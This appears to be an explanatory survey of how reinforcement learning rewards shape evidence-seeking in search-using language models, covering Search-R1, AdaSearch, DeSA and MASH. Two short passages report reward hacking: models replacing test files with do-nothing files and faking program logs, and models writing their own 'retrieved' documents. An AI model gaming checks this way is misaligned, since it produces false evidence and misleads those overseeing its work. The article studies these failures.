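# How training shapes the way tool-using language models seek evidence

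## What evidence-seeking is and how it is trained

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, using weights set during training. What it can recall from those weights is its parametric knowledge, which stops at the date of the last training text and is patchy on rare subjects even before then. Developers therefore connect models to tools such as search engines, file readers and code interpreters, and many systems also let the model ask the user questions. Evidence-seeking is any such action a model takes to learn something before it answers. Examples include looking up a train time and running a test before reporting a bug as fixed.

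Models with access to a search tool may use it differently. One may search for facts it could have recalled, while another answers from faulty memory when it could have searched. These habits come largely from training. Developers let the model attempt a task many times, score the attempts, and adjust the weights so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more likely. What the model learns therefore depends heavily on what the score measures. Developers may reward only correct answers, or they may also reward accurate confidence, admissions of ignorance, or answers supported by the search results. A recurring question in the research is whether rewards for finishing the task or rewards for calibration and truthfulness determine how a model seeks evidence.

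### One question through the loop

Suppose a user asks what time the Central Library closes on Saturday. Lambert, in *Basics of LLM Tool Use and The Road to Today’s Agents*, a 2026 lecture, describes the system as weights plus tools plus a harness, the program that runs around the weights. The harness passes the question to the model along with a list of the tools and the format for calling each one. The model first writes out its reasoning that many cities have a Central Library and that opening hours change. Then it writes a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names the search tool and gives a query. The model can only produce text, so the harness runs the search and adds the results to the context, the text from which the model continues writing.

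Suppose the search results cover libraries in three cities. If the user mentioned a city earlier, the model can search again with that city in the query. Otherwise it can ask which city the user means. It can also give the closing time of the best-known of the three libraries, or abstain, which means declining to answer, such as by saying "I don't know". A search or a question continues the loop, and an answer or an abstention ends it. A rollout is one complete attempt, including all its tool calls and the final answer. Rollouts vary greatly in length. Lambert gives an example where one has two tool calls and another has two hundred.

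### Four decisions

The loop contains four decisions that are easy to confuse: whether to seek evidence, what to seek, when to stop, and how to report what remains uncertain. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) similarly separates whether and when to retrieve, how to word the query, and how to use what comes back. Reporting uncertainty should be treated separately because a model can search well and still present a guess as a finding.

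A model can get the first decision wrong in two ways. It can answer from memory when its memory is wrong, or it can over-search, which means searching when it already knows the answer or when no search could supply it. For example, no web page records which of two colours a particular user would prefer.

The most useful evidence is the observation that would most change the probabilities of the possible answers. After the first search in the library example, the three cities might be equally likely, at one third each. These probabilities, given the evidence gathered so far, are the posterior, and the information gain of an observation is how much it changes them. A search on the architecture of Central Libraries would not change the posterior, while the user's reply to "Which city?" would raise one city's probability to nearly 1 and lower the others to nearly 0. Asking the user may therefore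 be more useful than searching the web again.

After each result, the model must decide again whether to seek more evidence or stop, with a new posterior and more time and money already spent. Many systems cap the number of actions, which ends the search but doesn't teach the model when it has enough evidence. Training can also target this decision directly. The survey *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes FrugalRAG, a method that teaches an explicit stop action, trading further queries against confidence.

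The last decision is how to word the answer. "It closes at five" and "The library's page gives five o'clock, but the page is two years old" may be based on the same evidence. A scorer that only checks for the string "five" gives both the same mark.

### When a single search is worth its cost

There is an exact rule for whether to search in the simplest case, where a model has one question and can search at most once. The rule comes from the formal setting in *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026), a paper whose experiments test what happens when a model receives an estimate of its own chance of being right. In this setting, the model either explores or commits to an answer. A right answer earns 1 if the model gives it immediately and γ, a number between 0 and 1, if the model searches first. A wrong answer earns 0 in either case.

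Write p_da for the chance that a direct answer from memory is right, and p_ret for the chance that an answer after retrieval is right. Answering at once has an expected reward of p_da. Searching first has an expected reward of γ × p_ret. The model should therefore search when

$$\gamma \times p_{ret} \ge p_{da}.$$

If p_ret = 0.80 and γ = 0.90, the threshold is their product, 0.72. If the model's chance of recalling the closing time correctly (p_da) is 0.40, a search raises the expected reward from 0.40 to 0.72, so it should search. If the chance is 0.85, a search lowers the expected reward to 0.72, so it should answer. Searching would be a mistake here even without a penalty, since 0.80 is below 0.85: retrieved pages can be wrong or irrelevant and can lead a model to abandon a correct answer. The penalty changes the decision only when p_da is between 0.72 and 0.80. At 0.75, for example,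 a search would make the answer slightly more likely to be right but lower the expected reward from 0.75 to 0.72.

The rule is sensitive to γ. When γ is 1, searching carries no penalty and the threshold is 0.80. When γ is 0.50, the threshold drops to 0.40, so a model can be more likely to be wrong than right and should still answer from memory. Someone has to choose γ by judging how much delay and computing expense a right answer is worth, because no fact determines it. Until γ is set, "over-searching", in the sense of using too much time and computing to get evidence, has no meaning.

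The rule doesn't account for abstention, because "I don't know" gets the same reward of 0 as a wrong answer, so guessing is never worse than admitting ignorance. It also assumes that p_da is known, whereas a model in use has only an estimate. If the true value is 0.40 and the estimate is 0.90, the model answers at once and its expected reward is 0.40, when searching would have given it 0.72. Underestimating p_da reduces the expected reward less in this example. If the true value is 0.85 and the estimate is 0.50, the model searches needlessly and loses 0.13.

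### Calibration, accuracy and truthfulness

The quality of such estimates depends on calibration, which is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a model says it is 70% sure of each of its answers to a hundred questions and gets 70 right, it is calibrated on that set. If it gets only 50 right, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

Expected calibration error is a common measure of the gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. To compute it, one groups the answers by stated confidence, finds the difference in each group between the average confidence and the share of right answers, and averages these differences, weighted by group size. Ding and colleagues asked a model to state its confidence on questions from PopQA, a test of little-known facts, and measured an error of 0.618, an average gap of about 60 percentage points. They then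 used separate questions to fit a correction curve that maps each stated confidence to the success rate observed at that confidence, which reduced the error to 0.029. The correction adjusted the stated confidences without changing the model's weights.

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right, which is different from calibration. A model that answers 40 of 100 obscure questions correctly and states 40% confidence each time is perfectly calibrated but usually wrong. If it instead answered 90 correctly while stating 60% confidence each time, it would be accurate but badly calibrated.

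The first of these models also shows that calibration alone is not enough to guide searching. Suppose it recalls 40 of the 100 answers with certainty and has no idea about the other 60. With γ × p_ret at 0.72, the best policy is to answer the 40 and search for the 60, for an expected total of 40 + 43.2 = 83.2 points. A model that states 40% confidence on every question has zero calibration error, but it is always below the threshold, so it searches all 100 times for an expected total of 72. To search selectively, a model also needs to be more confident on the questions it can answer than on the ones it can't.

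Truthfulness concerns what a model asserts. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) tested a browsing model on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Answers are scored separately for truth and informativeness, so "I have no comment" counts as truthful but uninformative. GPT-3, the model WebGPT was built on, gave that reply to 49% of the questions under one prompt. A model can therefore be truthful by saying very little, even if it answers almost no questions correctly. Calibration does not guarantee truthfulness. If a model has a sound internal estimate of 70% for each of its answers but states them all as plain fact, 30% of those statements will be false, and the user will not know which ones.

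### From scores to changed behaviour

Reinforcement learning is a kind of machine learning in which a system tries things, receives scores, and shifts towards what scored well. For tool-using models, the scores fall into two broad kinds. An outcome reward depends only on the final answer. It is simple to set up, since the trainer needs only a question, a known answer and a way to compare the model's answer with the known one, but it gives a lucky guess the same score as a careful search. A process reward is a score for a single step within a rollout, such as a query that brought in new information. Li and colleagues cite StepSearch, a method that rewards each search step for information gain and penalises redundant ones. Trainers can use process rewards to favour good queries over wasted ones, provided that something can judge the steps reliably. The discounted reward in the search rule falls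 between the two kinds, because it gives one score to the whole rollout but depends on how many searches the rollout contains.

Models can game either kind of reward. Lambert reports that models training on command-line tasks replaced the test files with files that do nothing, and faked programs by printing simulated logs. This is a problem for evidence-seeking because a check that the model has rigged produces both what looks like evidence and an undeserved reward.

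Scores alone change nothing until an algorithm turns them into new weights. The algorithm in most of this work is GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, which Shao and colleagues introduced for mathematical reasoning in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Its idea is to judge each rollout against its siblings. For one question the model produces a group of rollouts, a scorer gives each a reward r, and the algorithm computes for rollout i

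$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)},$$

the advantage, where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards in the group spread. Every token that the model wrote in rollout i then becomes more likely if A_i is positive and less likely if it is negative. Older methods needed a second model, often as large as the first, to predict how well a rollout should have gone. In GRPO the group average does that job. The price is more sampling, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO often runs with far more samples per prompt for this reason. Shao and colleagues drew 64 per question.

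Two brakes keep the updates small. Let ρ be the ratio between a token's probability under the new weights and its probability under the weights that produced the rollout. For each token, the algorithm maximises

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big) - \beta\, D_{KL}.$$

Clipping removes any gain from moving ρ more than ε away from 1 in the favoured direction. The last term, weighted by β, penalises drift from a fixed reference model. When the model uses tools, trainers also leave the text that a tool returned out of the calculation, so that the model reads search results without learning to write them itself.

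For example, a model might attempt one question in eight rollouts, each with an outcome reward of 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one. Four rollouts search, and three of those are right. The other four answer from memory, and one of those is right. The mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so each right rollout has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. The advantages add up to +2 for the searching rollouts and −2 for the others. After the update, the model is more likely to search on questions like this one, even though searching itself earned no reward.

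The same arithmetic explains several weaknesses. One of the four searching rollouts failed, and the algorithm makes every step in it less likely, including a query that may have been excellent. In a successful rollout, three pointless searches get the same credit as the useful steps. Lambert puts a long agent rollout at 100,000 to a million tokens, all of which share a single score. When all rollouts score alike, as *VeriGate* (2026) points out, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. This matters for over-searching because, when all eight rollouts on an easy question are right, four with a search and four without, an outcome reward does not push the model to skip the search.

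A penalty for searching creates that pressure, and GRPO magnifies it. Suppose the four rollouts without a search get a reward of 1 and the four with one search get 0.9. The mean is 0.95 and the standard deviation is 0.05, so the advantages are again +1 and −1, the same as in the group where the rollouts differed in correctness. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, a small penalty has the same effect as a large one when it is the only difference between the rollouts' rewards.

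Shao and colleagues also describe a version of GRPO for process rewards. A second model scores each reasoning step in each rollout, the algorithm normalises these scores across the group, and each token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores from its own step onwards. An early query therefore gets credit for what it led to, but not for the steps before it. This assigns credit more precisely than a single score for the whole rollout, although a poor query followed by a good recovery still shares in the credit for the recovery.

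### A short history: from imitation to reward

Models learned to browse before this machinery existed. In 2021 Nakano and colleagues gave GPT-3 a text-only browser with commands to search, follow a link, scroll, find text on the page, quote a passage, and end the browsing. One version of the end command led to an answer, and the other skipped the answer when a question was nonsensical or controversial. All four decisions were present in rudimentary form. People used the same browser to answer about 6,000 questions, mostly from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, and the team first trained the model to reproduce their commands.

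The second source of learning was people's preferences between pairs of the model's answers. The team collected about 21,500 of these comparisons and used most of them to train a reward model, which predicts which answer a person would prefer. Their best system generated 64 answers by imitation and kept the one the reward model ranked highest, without using reinforcement learning. Human judges preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time. They preferred it to plain imitation 68% of the time, while a version trained by reinforcement learning was preferred to plain imitation 58% of the time. One explanation the team offers is that sampling many attempts lets the system visit many more pages and judge what it finds with hindsight.

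On TruthfulQA, the system's answers were true 75% of the time and both true and informative 54% of the time, better than GPT-3 on both measures. But the reward model measured how well an answer persuaded a human judge who could see its references. Nakano and colleagues note that this gives a model an incentive to pick references that look convincing, whether or not they represent the evidence fairly.

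*Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) trained a model with 6.7 billion parameters to use tools with almost no human demonstrations. The model proposed places in ordinary web text where a call to a calculator, a search engine or another tool might help. The team ran the calls and compared how well the model predicted the words that followed with and without the result. They kept a call only if the result improved the prediction by more than a set margin, and then trained the model on the text with the remaining calls inserted. For example, in a sentence about the length of the Nile, a call that returned "6,853 km" just before that figure passed easily. The filter is similar to information gain, but it measures how much a result helps predict text that someone has already written, and it let some useless calls through.

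The trained model was slightly selective about when to call a tool. On T-REx, a test of completing factual statements, it called a tool for 40.3% of the examples under the standard way of generating text. It scored 44.3 on the examples where it made no call, against 34.9 on all examples with its tools switched off, so the calls had gone mostly to the facts it was least able to supply without them. When Schick and colleagues made the model more likely to call, it did so on 98.1% of the examples. The overall score rose from 47.8 to 53.5, and the selectivity disappeared. The test did not penalize calls, so calling nearly every time scored best. The method had no way to account for the resources a call uses, as the team acknowledges. It also could not refine a query after a poor result or feed one tool's output into another.

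Reinforcement learning on final answers became the dominant method in 2025. Li and colleagues attribute the shift to the limits of imitation. A model that copies human research traces, they argue, learns one person's way of breaking down a question and gets little practice in recovering from its own bad searches. Reinforcement learning doesn't require such traces, though in the standard recipe the model may first imitate a small set of examples to learn the format. The model then produces rollouts in which markers separate its reasoning, queries, the returned results and the final answer. A scorer checks the answer, often adding a small bonus for correct format, and GRPO or its predecessor PPO updates the weights.

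The choice of training questions affects what a model learns as much as the reward does. Li and colleagues report that DeepResearcher dropped every question that the starting model could answer within ten tries. A question that the model answers correctly 40% of the time (p_da = 0.40) has a more than 99% chance of being dropped, if the tries are independent. Searching is the right choice for almost all the remaining questions, so they give a model little chance to learn when to rely on memory. IKEA, another method in the survey, mixes questions that the model can answer from memory with questions that need a search. Search-R1, which Li and colleagues treat as the reference version of the recipe, rewarded only a correct final answer.

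## Search-R1: rewarding only the right answer

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a single score for the final answer is enough to teach a language model to use a search engine. The model has no human search traces to copy, and its searches are not scored. The reward does not measure calibration or truthfulness either, so the experiment shows how a model seeks evidence when only a correct final answer counts.

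### How a rollout works

The prompt instructs the model to reason each time it gets new information, and states that it can call a search engine as often as it likes if it lacks some knowledge. The model writes each query between two text markers, and the harness adds the three best passages to the context between another pair. The model ends the rollout by writing an answer between a third pair. If it writes neither a query nor an answer, the harness inserts a line telling it to rethink. A rollout can contain at most four actions, enough for three searches and an answer.

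The search engine covers a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. It uses E5, a model that turns queries and passages into lists of numbers, to find the passages closest to the query. A fixed collection makes training repeatable, but the language model never searches the live web during training, with its spam and contradictory pages.

Jin and colleagues leave the retrieved passages out of the training update. Their best 7-billion-parameter model answered 43.1% of test questions correctly when trained this way, compared with 34.3% when the update included the passages.

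The reward is exact match, which gives 1 if the final answer is the same string as the reference answer and 0 otherwise. Capitals and punctuation are usually ignored, but the wording must match. If the reference is "McComb, Mississippi", "McComb" scores 0. Jin and colleagues gave no bonus for correct format because their model already followed it, and they avoided a learned reward model partly because it would have required more computation. Of the four decisions in the loop, the first three (whether to search, what to search for and when to stop) affect the reward only through the final answer. The fourth, how to report uncertainty, has no effect on the reward, and "I don't know" scores the same as a wrong answer.

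### What the training achieved

The main experiments used the 3-billion and 7-billion-parameter models from Qwen2.5, an open model family from Alibaba. Jin and colleagues trained them on two datasets. Questions in Natural Questions mostly need one fact, while those in HotpotQA are "multi-hop", meaning they need facts from more than one article. They then tested the models on both datasets and on five others that they had not used in training.

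Search-R1 outperformed standard retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system searches once with the user's question and the model answers from the results. With the 7-billion-parameter model, average accuracy across the seven sets was 43.1% for Search-R1 and 30.4% for the standard method, a relative gain of 41%. With the 3-billion-parameter model, the figures were 32.5% and 27.0%, a gain of 20%. Reinforcement learning without a search engine brought the larger model to only 27.6%, so the improvement came from practice at searching, not just at answering questions.

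The largest gains over a single search came on multi-hop questions. On Bamboogle, a small set of these, the score rose from 20.8% to 43.2%, while on TriviaQA, which is mostly single facts, it rose from 58.5% to 63.8%. One question in the paper asks for the birthplace of the singer behind a women's fragrance called Curious. The model trained without search guessed Beyoncé and answered Houston. The Search-R1 model looked up the fragrance, found that it was Britney Spears's, and searched for her birthplace. A single search can't do this reliably, because the second query needs a name that only the first result supplies.

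The model learned to search more as training went on. In the first 100 updates, its responses became shorter as it dropped filler words. After that, they grew longer as the model searched more and retrieved more text, and the reward also rose.

However, rewarding the answer does not always teach a model to search from scratch. In *R1-Searcher*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a model in two stages. In the first, on 350 questions, the model earned 0.5 for searching at least once and 0.5 for correct format, whether or not its answer was right. In the second, on about 8,100 harder questions, the reward depended on how closely the answer's words matched the reference, with a penalty of 2 for bad format. A Llama model trained without the first stage stopped using the search engine entirely and answered from memory. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that appears in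 some of the rollouts, so a model that almost never searches has little chance of being rewarded for it. The format rules also had to prevent the model from cheating by writing its own "retrieved" documents without running a query.

### Why the model searches every time

In *AdaSearch*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether the 7-billion-parameter Search-R1 model released by Jin's team searched only when it needed to. They also asked the model to answer each question from memory alone, and labelled the question "search not needed" if that answer was right. The model could answer 27.6% of the questions this way, but it searched on every one.

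Its score for deciding when to search was therefore 0. The score is an F1, which combines how often the model was right when it skipped a search with what share of the unnecessary searches it skipped. A model that never skips a search gets 0, however few of its searches are unnecessary. Searching was the right decision on the other 72.4% of questions, but the score doesn't count those decisions. The 0 shows that the model is not selective at all, but not that most of its searches were wasted.

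The behaviour follows from the reward. By the search rule, a model should search when γ × p_ret ≥ p_da. An exact-match reward has no discount for searching, so γ is 1 and the condition becomes p_ret ≥ p_da. If searching never lowers the chance of being right, this holds for every question, and always searching is optimal. On questions the model already knows, searching earns the same reward as answering from memory.

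Search-R1's reward favours searching on questions the model can't answer from memory, and neither encourages nor discourages it on questions the model knows well. Because the same weights handle both kinds of question, the habit of searching spreads from the first kind to the second.

The assumption that searching never hurts is only approximately true. Before training, a single search lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's score on one multi-hop test set, 2WikiMultiHopQA, from 25.0% to 23.5%. After training, the model with search beat the model trained without it on all seven test sets. A misleading passage may still replace a correct memory on some questions, but the model could benefit from skipping those searches only if it recognised them in advance.

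Constant searching is a fault, then, mostly because of effects the reward doesn't measure. Lin and colleagues list the expense of extra searches, exposure to noisy or malicious pages, and the risk of leaking private details in a query. A developer who cares about these has to account for them in training.

### Training the decision separately

AdaSearch does this without penalizing searches. In its first stage, the model practises each question once from memory and once with the search engine, and earns the exact-match reward in both cases. Lin and colleagues then sample several answers from memory for each training question. They label the question "yes, memory is enough" if at least half of the answers contain the right one, and "no" otherwise. In the second stage, the model reasons about whether it knows the answer, gives a yes or no, and earns a reward of 1 for agreeing with the label.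 In use, it makes this decision first, then answers from memory or starts searching.

Compared with Search-R1 training, this raised the decision score of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model from 0.1 to 54.0 out of 100 and lowered its accuracy from 38.1% to 36.0%. On a Llama model of the same size, the decision score rose from 2.1 to 60.6 and accuracy fell from 40.7% to 39.0%. The number of searches fell by 34–38%. A simpler alternative, which subtracted 0.05 per search from the reward for a correct answer, reduced accuracy further, to 33.2% on Qwen and 36.2% on Llama, because the models began to skip searches they needed.

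The decisions are still far from reliable. When AdaSearch chose to rely on memory, the Qwen version answered correctly only 45.1% of the time and the Llama version 53.0%. Users would therefore have little reason to believe the model when it explains that it already knows the answer. Part of the problem may be the label, which counts a question as known if the model gets it right half the time, even if searching would do much better.

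### Partial credit for nearly right answers

Exact match gives no information about how close a wrong answer was. A common alternative is token F1, which gives partial credit for the words that an answer shares with the reference. If P is the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference, and R is the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer, then

$$F1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

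If the correct answer is "McComb, Mississippi", the answer "McComb" has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, which gives a token F1 of 0.67. "Jackson, Mississippi" names the wrong city but still scores 0.5. Token F1 is more informative than exact match, but it reflects what the trainer wants less accurately.

Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, compared the two rewards on Qwen3.5-0.8B, a model with 0.8 billion parameters. They trained it with GRPO on MuSiQue, a difficult set of multi-hop questions, and tested it on the same seven sets as Search-R1. They also tried a third reward, token F1 with a floor, which gave 0.1 to a validly formatted answer even if it shared no words with the reference. They ran each reward with three random seeds, which change the order of the questions and the sampling of rollouts. The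 table shows the percentage of exactly right answers at each run's best point within the first 180 updates, the most that all nine runs completed.

| Reward | Seed 42 | Seed 43 | Seed 44 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token F1 with format floor | 32.2 | 29.2 | 30.8 | 30.7 |
| Token F1 | 31.3 | 28.3 | 31.8 | 30.5 |
| Exact match | 30.1 | 26.4 | 24.9 | 27.1 |

All nine runs scored far above the untrained model's 9.2%, so outcome rewards can teach even a very small model to search. But training with the exact-match reward produced the lowest exact-match score at every seed.

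The likely explanation is that GRPO gets no training signal from a group in which every rollout scores the same. Early in training, fewer than 5% of rollouts were exactly right, and each group had only five rollouts. If every rollout had a 4.7% chance of success, 79% of groups would contain no right answer and so produce no update. Token F1 gives a wrong answer a higher score if it shares a word with the reference, so more groups produce an update. Jayadas and colleagues present this explanation as a hypothesis, and they did not record how much rewards varied within groups. They did find that exact match produced the smallest updates at every seed, which supports the hypothesis.

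The models trained on exact match failed to finish 22.8% of their rollouts, against 12.7% with token F1 and 5.0% with the floor. When they did finish, they were no worse at answering. On multi-hop questions where they completed the rollout after two searches, they were right 38.6% of the time, slightly more often than the others. In the longest runs, the average number of searches fell from 6.6 to 3.4 with token F1 but only from 6.5 to 6.2 with exact match. Jayadas and colleagues suggest that a cap on the length of each rollout acted as a hidden penalty for searching, since a model that reached the cap never gave an answer. With token F1, finishing with a partly right answer earns a higher reward than reaching the cap, while with exact match both usually earn 0.

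This evidence comes from one model, one training set and three seeds. If the choice of reward made no difference, exact match would still have a 1/27 chance (about 0.037) of coming last at all three seeds, and there would be a 1/9 chance of some reward doing so. Training length also affected the ranking at seed 44, where the exact-match run recovered to 31.8% after 310 updates and overtook token F1 with the floor, at 30.9%, so exact match may just be slower to start. Jayadas and colleagues also chose each run's best point on the same questions used to report its score, which inflates all the figures, perhaps unequally.

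Results on larger models conflict. Song and colleagues found that token F1 had a much bigger advantage at 7 billion parameters, where 60.6% of the model's answers contained the right answer, against 39.7% with exact match. But *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (2026) reports that training with plain token F1 collapsed and the model stopped giving answers. The paper suggests this happened because a missing answer scores 0, the same as a wrong one, so the model can skip answering without a further penalty. Training became more stable with a penalty of 0.1 for not searching and another 0.1 for not answering. Nobody has yet shown what triggers the collapse, and the paper's explanation seems incomplete because exact match also gives 0 in both cases and the 0.8-billion-parameter model did not collapse under plain token F1.

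### Training search first and answering second

Partial credit still depends only on the answer. In *Beyond Outcome Reward*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) examined the searches of models they had trained on exact match. With the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, 23.36% of rollouts had an obvious defect: no search, a repeated query, or a malformed or empty one. These rollouts ended in a right answer 19.78% of the time, compared with 52.04% for the rest. Some of that gap may arise because hard questions lead to both repeated queries and wrong answers. The finding also qualifies the AdaSearch result, since some models with this kind of training do skip searches. However, Wang and colleagues count answering without a search as a defect, while Lin and colleagues count it as a success whenever the model's memory is right.

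Their remedy, called DeSA, trains the two skills in separate stages. In the first stage, the reward is 1 if the right answer appears anywhere in the retrieved text, regardless of the model's final answer. In the second stage, the reward is exact match. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the share of defective rollouts fell to 14.60% after the first stage and 6.96% after the second. The share of rollouts that retrieved the right answer was 64.5%, compared with 59.5% under ordinary exact-match training. Average accuracy across the seven sets rose from 33.6% to 36.3% for the 3-billion-parameter model (a relative gain of 8.0%) and from 39.6% to 41.8% for the 7-billion-parameter model (a relative gain of 5.6%).

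The order of training matters. When Wang and colleagues added the two rewards together and trained in one stage, the smaller model reached only 35.0%. Training too long in the first stage also did harm. After about 50 updates, the model kept getting better at retrieving the answer, but its own answers suddenly got worse because the reward didn't require it to use what it had found. An extra penalty for defective searches further reduced the defects but lowered final accuracy.

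These gains are small compared with the effect of other choices. Wang and colleagues compared DeSA with a version of Search-R1 that used the same starting model and GRPO. The best 7-billion-parameter Search-R1 model, which started from a different version of Qwen2.5 and used the older PPO algorithm, had scored 43.1%, higher than DeSA's 41.8%. DeSA also doesn't teach the model to search only when it needs to. Its first reward is always 0 without a search, so the model learns to find the answer in a document even when it could have recalled it.

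### The credit problem

In the fragrance example, the Search-R1 model had everything it needed after two searches. The second returned a passage saying that Spears was born in McComb, Mississippi. Although the model had already noted the state, it then searched for McComb's location. Jin and colleagues interpret this third search as self-verification, but a search about the town could not have revealed a mistake about where Spears was born.

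Suppose this were one of five GRPO rollouts for the question and the other four were wrong. The mean reward would be 0.2 and the standard deviation 0.4, so the successful rollout would have an advantage of +2. GRPO would apply that +2 to all three queries, making the pointless search more likely along with the two that found the answer. If one of the other rollouts had also identified Spears but misread her birthplace, its good first query would still get an advantage of −0.5.

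PPO, which Jin and colleagues used for this model, can reduce the problem. It trains a second model to predict the final reward from each point in the rollout, and with their settings a token's advantage is roughly the actual reward minus that prediction. Once the birthplace is in the context, a good prediction would be close to 1, so the third search would get an advantage near 0. Training would then reinforce the third search less than the first, but it still wouldn't discourage it.

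Misplaced credit seems to be common. *STAMP* (2026) reports that 83.5% of the steps in correct rollouts produced no evidence, while 7.0% of the steps in incorrect rollouts found something useful. A step that produces no evidence can still help by ruling out a possibility, but rewarding the whole rollout reinforces many steps that contributed little.

Several methods from 2026 try to assign credit more precisely. STAMP traces each piece of verified evidence back to the action that first brought it in, and gives that action a larger share of the rollout's advantage. It never changes the advantage's sign, so a useful search in a failed rollout still becomes less likely. *ABSeeker* (2026) works backwards from the known answer to the clues that lead to it, and scores every step against those clues whether or not the rollout succeeded. But step rewards can create new incentives. *Evidence-Based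 Credit Assignment for Search-Augmented Language Models* (2026) points out that averaging the evidence gained over the number of searches would favour a model that stops after one lucky result. Its method counts over a fixed three searches instead, and carries the evidence forward if the model stops early.

It is hard to tell how much these methods help because each team uses its own document collection and settings. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (2026) argues that, without a common set-up, the reported gains could come from better credit assignment or just from favourable test conditions.

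## MASH: charging for each search

Search-R1's habit of searching for facts it already knew is a case of what Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *SMART*, call tool overuse. They also give it a measure. Let α be the share of all questions that a model answers correctly without tools, and β the share of those same questions on which it calls a tool anyway. The overuse rate is

$$O = \alpha \times \beta.$$

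For the Search-R1 model in the AdaSearch test, β is 1, so the overuse rate equals α, or 27.6%. Qian and colleagues found a rate above 50% for Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. They also gave two agent systems, XAgent and AgentGPT, 50 problems that need no tools, with instructions to use tools only when necessary. Both used tools repeatedly and took about ten times as long as the underlying model alone. Because O can never exceed α, a low rate may only mean that the model can answer very few of the questions without tools.

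*SMART* cut tool use by 24% by training models to imitate solutions its team had written, in which every step gives a reason for using a tool or doing without one. In *MASH*, Gul, Cardie and Goyal (2026) instead penalize each search, so that the model learns through reinforcement learning which questions warrant one. They then use the same model to admit ignorance when no search engine is available.

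### The reward and the warm start

The reward in MASH is a product:

$$r = r_{acc} \times r_{help}.$$

The first factor is 1 if the answer is an exact match and 0 otherwise, so a wrong answer earns 0 however little the model searched. The second is a discount between 0 and 1 that depends on the other rollouts for the same question. The correct rollouts with the fewest searches keep their full reward, and correct rollouts with more searches lose part of it. For example, if no correct rollout used fewer than two searches, those that used two keep their full reward.

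Gul and colleagues tried three discounts:

- Exponential decay multiplies the reward by λ for every search beyond n, with λ = 0.5 on Natural Questions and 0.8 on the other datasets.
- OTC, which comes from an earlier method of that name, uses cos(πm/(2m + c)) when some correct rollout did not search at all, where c is the maximum number of searches (5 here). Otherwise it uses sin(πm/(m + n)).
- OTC-Strict is the same, except that when some correct rollout did not search, every rollout that did search gets 0.

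Training a base model directly on these rewards often failed. With OTC-Strict, the model stopped searching on two of the three datasets. Gul and colleagues therefore start with a short stage of imitation. For each of 1,000 training questions, they pick a number of searches at random (0, 1 or 2) and have a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, produce a rollout with exactly that many. They keep a correct rollout where they can get one, but 35% of the examples end in a wrong answer. These examples teach the smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, how to search once, twice or not at all, but not when to do so. On Natural Questions, its tendency to search after this stage differed by only 1.55 percentage points between questions it always got right and those it always got wrong. Any link between searching and knowledge must therefore come from the next stage, GRPO, which runs for 400 updates with 16 rollouts per question.

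### Results with the search engine

The three datasets are Natural Questions, HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, with a separate model for each. The table gives accuracy, as judged by another language model, and the average number of searches per question.

| Method | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 (no penalty) | 57.3%, 1.00 | 56.3%, 3.00 | 45.4%, 2.98 |
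| OTC | 58.9%, 1.00 | 44.8%, 0.81 | 39.6%, 1.57 |
| MASH with OTC-Strict | 56.4%, 0.64 | 53.3%, 1.10 | 46.2%, 1.64 |

On the two multi-hop datasets, MASH beats OTC by 8.6 and 6.6 points. It comes close to Search-R1 on one and slightly beats it on the other, with far fewer searches.

Most of this gain comes from the warm start rather than the search penalty. When Gul and colleagues kept the ordinary OTC penalty and added only the warm start, accuracy reached 55.4% on HotpotQA and 46.0% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, an average gain of 8.5 points. Without a warm start, the OTC model searched exactly once on 80% of HotpotQA questions and was right on 40% of those. The warm-started models had learned to search a second time and did so on the harder questions. The gain was also smaller on other models, at 3.6 points on HotpotQA for Qwen2.5-7B and 2.3 for Qwen3-4B.

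The harsher penalty changed the model's behavior on Natural Questions, where one search usually suffices. Under the ordinary OTC penalty, the model searched on practically every question, with or without a warm start. Under OTC-Strict, it answered 36% of the questions from memory and got 57.4% of those right, compared with 55.8% of the questions on which it searched once. It had evidently picked out questions it knew, because its accuracy without search would have been much lower on a random 36%.

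### Reading a search request as "I don't know"

If a model searches only when its memory is likely to fail, an attempt to search is a sign of uncertainty. Gul and colleagues use this to get abstentions from a model that was never rewarded for abstaining. After training, they remove the search engine. If the model writes an answer, the system returns it. If the model writes a query, the system stops the rollout and reports an abstention.

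The MASH paper compares its result with methods that train abstention directly. The strongest was DPO, which learns from pairs of a preferred and a rejected reply. Unlike MASH, DPO needed labels for which questions the model knew, so the team first sampled ten answers to every training question to determine them. It then paired the right answer with "I abstain", marking the right answer as better for known questions and "I abstain" as better for unknown ones.

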